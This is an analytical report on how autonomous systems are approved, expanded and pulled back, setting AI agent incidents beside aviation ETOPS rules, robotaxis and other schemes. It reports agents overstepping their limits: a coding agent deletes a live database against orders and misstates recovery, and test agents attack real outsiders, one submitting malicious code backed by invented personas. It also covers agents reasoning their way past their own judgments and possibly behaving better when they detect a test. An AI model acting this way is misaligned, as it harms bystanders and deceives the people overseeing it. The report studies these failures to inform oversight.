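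The shop's small size limited its losses more than its legal mistakes. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which a 1958 US law prohibits. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Staff stepped in both times. A business whose employees know less about the agent or the relevant law might not catch such mistakes.

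### The Replit database

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin wrote on X that he had already told the agent repeatedly to make no more changes. The deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him that he couldn't get them back, but he later restored them.

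Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, but the agent still had permission to alter the database his application was using. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. With a separate copy to work on, the agent could have made the same mistake without touching the live records. Its false answer about recovery is a different problem, because users who believe an undo function won't work may not try it.

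### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise, such as finding a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left the test environment open to the internet so that the agents could download tools. To measure the models' full abilities, it also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

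In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

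Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. The interval assumes that the runs were independent. They weren't quite, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

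The environment protected AISI much better than it protected the public. It isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the agents could reach the maintainer without breaking out, because AISI had given them the connection. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed it on the last morning, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

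Some of the exercises were faulty because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. It now requires a reason for each grant of internet access, and is adding checks that the intended solution works and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

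### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). During the incident, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. The investigators wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program generating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately,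 they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would cause harm. However, the size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models.

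This is a problem for any gate that relies on asking a model what it would do or whether an action is allowed. Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then act against it in the middle of a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", meaning that it interpreted evidence in favour of the conclusion that let it continue the task. For example, the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, and a model's written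 reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

### Why newer models attacked less

To see whether the incident was a freak event, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also recorded the main reason a model gave when it held back:

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
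|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it saw no workable way to attack, so its score might rise with better tools or an easier target. Opus 5.5 mainly cited the scope of the task or the possible harm, which is more reassuring if it would also hold back for those reasons outside a test.

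XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic names better training as a possible cause of the improvement in its newer models, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs, and its successors did so much more often. AISI's caution seems justified, because these results don't show which explanation is right. For Astra, recognising the test may instead have made its behaviour worse. It correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might have attacked less in a real network.

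### Other breaches, in tests and in ordinary use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that the company had already found in its own testing, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Neither AISI, which opened its environment on purpose, nor Anthropic's partner, which did so by accident, had a second barrier that reliably kept the agents away from outsiders.

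Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes what happened to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better training or a better firewall alone would have addressed only one of these causes.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

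AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That holds for attacks as elaborate as the one by Mythos 5, but agents in ordinary use have also acted against people who obstructed them. Anthropic (2026) recounts that after a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

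### Incidents without a rate

Nobody publishes a count of software agents' actions comparable to Waymo's mileage, so a rise in reported incidents doesn't show whether the rate per action has risen. Suppose the press reports ten serious incidents one year and 40 the next. The rate fell by 60% if agents took ten times as many actions in the second year, and doubled if they took twice as many.

The incident rate Anthropic found depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider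 search included a vast amount of work in which an agent had little opportunity to attack anyone. AISI's 10 runs in 122 give a rate of one in 12, under conditions that made trouble unusually likely. None of these figures is a rate for agents in ordinary use.

A useful count would record opportunities for harm, which might include messages an email agent sends to strangers or commands a coding agent runs that could alter a live system. Developers could produce such figures for their own products, as Anthropic did when it classified almost a million tool uses by whether they were reversible. Counting would be harder for agents that run on other people's computers.

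### What the law requires companies to report

The Record reported that the incidents of summer 2026 raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Much of what the public knows about them comes from organisations that chose to publish. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects cases from news reports and public submissions. It is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it misses failures that companies keep private.

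Two laws in force in 2026 require some reports. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers cases where losing control of a model causes death or injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

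The attack on the open-source project appears to fall outside that definition, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these mainly as incidents that have caused harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A malicious contribution that a maintainer rejects would probably not qualify either.

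Both laws therefore exclude many of the near misses that would be most useful as early warnings, whereas California requires robotaxi companies to report even hard braking. The two laws also place the reporting duty on the developers of large models, so a business that connects such a model to its own database, or a hobbyist who lets an agent act freely on other people's projects, can cause an incident without having to tell either authority.

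## Deciding when to expand, hold back or retreat

Neither California's incident law nor the EU's sets a number of failures at which a developer must pull a system back. Aviation regulators have set such numbers for airliners with two engines. If one engine stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so the rules limit how far from an airport it may fly. In 1953 the US limit was 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and its 2007 rule made longer limits possible. The scheme is called ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations.

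### The engine-shutdown gate for airliners

The gate depends mainly on how often engines shut down in flight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K* sets the rates that a combination of aircraft and engine must achieve across all the airlines using it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets the rates at which a single airline must review its own operations. Both use a 12-month average:

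| Limit | Highest rate to qualify, per 100,000 engine-hours | Airline's rate that triggers a review | Experience the airline needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 5, with fixes expected to bring it down to 2 | 5 | 12 months with the aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 2 | 3 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 1 | 2 | An existing 180-minute approval |

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes the formula behind the strictest rate. It gives the probability, per flight hour, that both engines fail independently:

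p = 2C(T − t) × Mt / T

Here T is the length of the flight and t is the length of the diversion, both in hours. C is the shutdown rate in normal cruise, about half the overall rate. M is the rate for the remaining engine, about twice the overall rate because that engine has to work harder. Suppose an engine fails ten hours into a 20-hour flight and the nearest airport is ten hours away. At an overall rate of 1 per 100,000 hours, the chance of losing either engine in the first ten hours is 1 in 10,000. The chance of then losing the other is 1 in 5,000. Multiplying these two chances and dividing by 20 hours gives one double failure per billion flight hours.

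No airline could fly enough hours to test that figure directly, but single shutdowns are common enough to count, and the formula links them to the rare disaster. Makers of robotaxis and software agents have no leading indicator so clearly linked to the harm they want to prevent.

The standard route to approval requires 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide. The 180-minute threshold allows five shutdowns over that period. An engine with a true rate of 3 shutdowns per 100,000 hours would still have a 24% chance of passing, so the count alone is a fairly weak test. The FAA therefore also examines the cause of each shutdown and generally requires a fix if the rate is above target. EASA normally asks for only 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine type, which suggests that the right amount of experience is partly a matter of judgement.

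Manufacturers can also qualify without any service experience. The FAA introduced this route with the Boeing 777, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The manufacturer has to show that it has removed the faults its earlier aircraft had. EASA also requires the engine to run through 3,000 simulated flights and three maximum-length diversions with its rotors deliberately unbalanced, after which engineers take it apart. For airlines, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) reports that most approvals after the early years came through an accelerated process that doesn't require experience with the particular aircraft and engine.

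### When an airline exceeds the rate

An airline that exceeds its trigger rate has 30 days to send the FAA a report on the cause and any correction. It doesn't automatically lose its approval, because one shutdown can push a small fleet above the trigger rate. A twin-engine aircraft that flies ten hours a day accumulates 7,300 engine-hours a year. For an airline with six of them, a single shutdown produces a rate of 2.3 per 100,000 hours, which is above the trigger for the longest flights. The shutdown stays in the average for a year. The FAA will shorten the limit or revoke approval if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem that the airline hasn't corrected. EASA also notes that a single event may warrant action even when the rate is acceptable.

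Regulators took such action in April 2018 over some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines. At high thrust, certain compressor blades could vibrate until they cracked. When one engine stops, pilots raise the thrust on the other, so the first failure made the second more likely. This violated the formula's assumption that the two failures are independent. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported that the limit fell from 330 minutes to 140, and that these engines powered about a quarter of all 787s. Nine days after the first order, the FAA published a revised one in the Federal Register (2018). It took effect the same day without prior public comment, gave airlines four days to change their flight manuals, and barred engines at three thrust ratings from ETOPS flights. The FAA acted on several engine failures and many cracked blades, without waiting for an aircraft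 to lose both engines.

The overall record of ETOPS is good. Flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to 1 per 100,000 engine-hours or lower, half the lowest rate the FAA had once thought possible. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but the FAA credits ETOPS design and maintenance rules with much of the gain.

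The gate's main weakness is that it can miss causes that stop both engines. In August 2001 an Air Transat airliner lost both engines to a fuel leak and glided to a landing in the Azores, which the FAA called extremely lucky. No one could have predicted this from the engines' shutdown rate. The FAA's 2007 rule added a low-fuel warning to its requirements. Defense Daily had earlier criticised ETOPS planning for understating such failures, and gave a hypothetical case in which one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine. On EASA's assumptions, an engine that just meets the 180-minute threshold has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of failing independently during a three-hour diversion, so the hypothetical shared cause would be about eight times as likely to stop it.

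### The parts of a sound gate

The ETOPS scheme and the failures of other schemes suggest that a gate needs six parts. One is a stated claim, because a record can't support a step if nobody has said what the record is supposed to show. Most of the BEYOND programme's drone flights had an observer watching the sky, so they were poor evidence for flying without one.

The gate also needs a threshold set in advance. Suppose a system isn't ready but has a 10% chance each month of producing a result that looks good. A company that checks every month and expands at the first such result has a 72% chance of expanding within a year.

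Exposure data, such as engine-hours or miles, turn a count of failures into a rate. Independent review matters because the company has an interest in which failures are counted. Limiting the size of each expansion keeps it within what the safety record can support. For an accident-free fleet, the confidence horizon is a way to calculate how much expansion that is. Finally, a trigger for reversal defines in advance what evidence would show that the approval was wrong.

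The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Stated claim | Threshold fixed beforehand | Exposure data | Independent review | Limit on step | Trigger for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (ETOPS) | Yes | Yes | Engine-hours | Aviation authority | Minutes from an airport | A set rate starts a review |
| Industrial robots (ISO 10218) | Yes | Force and distance | No | Installer's own measurements | Each application separately | Stops the robot, not the approval |
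| Delivery robots (city permits) | Rarely | No | Patchy | City officials | In some cities | City's discretion |
| Drones (SORA) | Yes | Yes | Varies by operator | Aviation authority | A defined operation | Authority's discretion |
| Robotaxis (California) | Safety case | Test miles, but no crash rate | Yes | DMV | Area and conditions, not fleet size | DMV's discretion |
| Sandbox (Doctronic in Utah) | Partly | Number of cases, but no pass mark | Yes | Partly | Counted stages | State's discretion |
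| Software agent (Claude in Chrome) | Partly | No figure | Tests, not real attacks | Company decides | User groups | None published |

The trigger for reversal is the part most often missing. Discretion lets a regulator respond to a fault nobody foresaw, as the FAA did with the 787, but it also lets the regulator put off an unpopular decision. A modest trigger can reduce that problem without forcing a shutdown. In Utah's newer trials, for example, a severe adverse event brings back a doctor's check of every prescription.

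A gate can have all six parts and still measure the wrong thing. ISO's force limits, for example, are precise but don't cover a humanoid falling on someone. The table is therefore better for judging whether outsiders can check a decision than whether the decision is safe.

### Proving safety before entry

The best argument for requiring proof of safety before entry into shared spaces is that the company chooses to create the risk and expects to profit from it, so it should bear the cost of finding out how large the risk is. Early mistakes may also do permanent harm, because a later software fix can't undo a pedestrian's death.

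The 777's approval shows that requiring evidence before entry can be practical. But Boeing's engineers had decades of experience with jet engines, largely understood how they failed, and could reproduce a long diversion on a test stand. Nobody can reproduce a whole city, so a regulator that demanded statistical proof of a robotaxi's death rate before any public driving would in effect ban robotaxis. Requiring proof before entry is more reasonable for a narrow claim, such as that a robot arm stops when someone opens the gate.

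### Expanding by steps

Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which a developer can resolve its uncertainty only by deploying at scale, but can't justify deployment while the uncertainty remains. Supporters of gradual expansion see small steps as a way out. Small steps limit how many people a hidden fault can hurt, and each one produces evidence that simulation can't. Problems that appeared in use include robotaxis blocking streets during a power cut and software agents meeting strangers who want to exploit them.

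Expanding in steps limits harm only if a bad result at one step can stop the next. If every review ends in approval, or if a company expands faster than problems can appear, the steps only spread an unrestricted launch over a longer period. Small steps also give little protection when a fault in a single unit can do enormous damage, because even the first step may be too large.

### Opening by default and relying on liability

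Under a third position, companies could operate without prior approval but would have to pay for the harm they cause. Its supporters can argue that a company knows its own product better than any official, and that liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Insurers can adjust premiums as claims arrive, without waiting for new regulation. They already have useful data, such as the Swiss Re comparison of Waymo's claims with those of human drivers. Small companies would also avoid an approval process that large ones can more easily afford.

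Liability works best when the injury is obvious, the cause is easy to prove and the company can pay. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets releases an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap. It would do less for a wheelchair user who finds a delivery robot blocking a ramp, because hardly anyone sues over a ten-minute detour, even if it happens every day.

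Texas comes closest to allowing robotaxis by default, although it now requires authorisation and can withdraw it. A place that allows autonomous systems by default still needs exposure data and a way to stop an operator, because a court may take years to decide a case while the same software keeps running.

### Keeping some systems separate

Separation can be a sensible permanent arrangement, not just a step toward sharing space with people. A self-driving metro train does its job on its own track, and running it on the street would add risk without much benefit. Bishop and colleagues count such trains, mine trucks and factory cranes among the vehicles whose safety is easiest to assess, because they do limited tasks in protected surroundings. A fence also keeps working when the software makes a mistake, and a software update can't remove it.

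The case for permanent separation is strongest where a single failure would be intolerable, because no achievable safety record could justify moving the system into shared space. An agent that can run dangerous laboratory equipment might belong in this group. But separation has drawbacks. It can close airspace to other aircraft, and a fence can't protect the people who go inside it to repair a robot. A permanent barrier also needs regular testing, because separation can fail unnoticed, as it did when a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's supposedly isolated hacking tests to the internet.

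### RAND's estimate of the cost of delay

Anyone who takes one of these positions has to account for the harm that continues while people wait. Kalra and Groves's RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compared policies for self-driving cars in the United States. One would allow consumer use once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others would wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios that varied in when the cars arrived, how widely people adopted them and how they improved.

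Waiting didn't reduce the long-term death toll in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy also saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. If a car is safer than the driver it replaces, it saves lives from its first day. Waiting could save more lives only if early deployment slowed later adoption or improvement. That could happen if a bad crash turned the public against the cars, and Cruise's suspension shows how quickly an operator can lose permission to operate.

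More seriously, the model treats the cars' safety as known when they enter service, as Koopman and Wagner point out. Suppose self-driving cars do a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. They would save about 400 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, but cause about 400 more deaths if they were 10% more dangerous. By the method in RAND's 2016 report, measuring a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles of driving. Waymo's driverless total in June 2026 was less than 1% of that, so a regulator could not have known that a car had passed the 10% threshold.

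Larger differences are easier to detect. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is well beyond what chance could explain, so the argument against delay is much stronger for Waymo in cities it already serves than for a new company with little mileage. The argument is also specific to cars, because a delivery robot that replaces a bicycle courier may not save any lives.

The usual objection to RAND's argument is that bystanders never consented to a trial. A lower expected death toll doesn't fully answer this, because the cars may hurt different people from those they save. But pedestrians don't individually consent to human drivers either, and the people who die during a delay didn't agree to it. Since a company can't ask everyone on a street, the closest substitute for consent is a public decision by an accountable body, with published results and compensation for those who are hurt. The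 objection is strongest when the people exposed to the risk gain nothing. For example, the maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked during a British government test had no say in the test and didn't benefit from it.

### Why retreat is harder than expansion

A company usually has to show that it is ready before it expands, but afterwards the regulator usually has to show that something is wrong, and early evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose a fleet injures two people a month on average and an update doubles that rate. Four injuries the next month would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because the old rate would produce four or more in about one month out of seven.

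By the time anyone considers suspending a service, the company has spent money on depots, vehicles and staff, and those costs continue while the vehicles stand idle. Customers have changed their habits too. A patient who relies on AI for refills may have stopped seeing a doctor regularly, and a clinic may have given the doctor's time to other work. Suspending the service would then create its own risk. The British financial sandbox dealt with this by requiring an exit plan before the test began, and cities could ask robotaxi companies for the same.

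Competition adds pressure not to withdraw, because a company that withdraws to fix a fault its rivals share may lose customers to systems that are no safer. A regulator can remove this disadvantage by applying the same restriction to every system with the fault, provided it knows which ones have it.

Regulators often don't know how safe a system is, because the evidence comes from the companies. This is a problem even in ETOPS. Defense Daily described crews idling a troubled engine instead of shutting it down, which kept the event out of the shutdown rate and may have increased the danger. One safeguard is to collect several kinds of evidence, so that a problem hidden in one shows up in another. US airlines must now report not only shutdowns but also unexplained changes in thrust, failures to obtain the desired power, and diversions caused by faults, within 96 hours.

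Approvals that expire put the burden of proof back on the company. Utah's sandbox agreements and Britain's robotaxi pilot permits expire, but California's deployment permits don't. Expiry works slowly, though, so it can't replace a way to stop a system immediately.

### Comparing the means of reversal

| Means | Who can order it | Speed | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Regulator, or the operator voluntarily | Immediate once ordered; for Cruise, 22 days after the crash | At most, supervised operation |
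| Recall | Manufacturer, or the safety regulator after an investigation | Weeks for Waymo's school-bus update | Usually the whole fleet, until the repair |
| Smaller area | Operator or regulator; emergency officials for temporary zones in California | Two minutes to direct cars out of a zone; four days for the 787's manuals | Operation elsewhere |
| Fleet cap | Operator or regulator | Cruise agreed to halve its fleet about a day after hitting a fire engine | The same software in fewer vehicles |
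| Remote rollback | Usually the company alone | Potentially minutes for an agent's permissions, hours for a fleet | The previous version, with its old faults |

The right choice depends on the fault. A smaller area helps when the danger is local, such as roadworks that the cars misread. A fleet cap reduces the number of cars that can block streets in a power cut, but each remaining car is as likely to stall as before. Rollback suits a fault that arrived with a recent update, and engineers can use it before they understand the fault. It is less attractive once the update has been running for weeks, because rolling back also removes any repairs the update included.

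Most of the delay in stopping a system usually comes before anyone gives the order. Waymo's cars drove with the school-bus fault for 33 days before the first known violation, and the company finished updating them eight weeks after that. At the UK AI Security Institute, staff took about three days to notice the agents' unsanctioned actions, then stopped them within an hour. In both cases, better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster way to stop the systems.

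A sudden stop can also be dangerous, as when Baidu's cars halted in fast traffic in Wuhan. Operators therefore need a way to withdraw a system gradually. They should rehearse it at full scale before they expand, because recalling ten cars to a depot doesn't show whether a thousand can get there at once.
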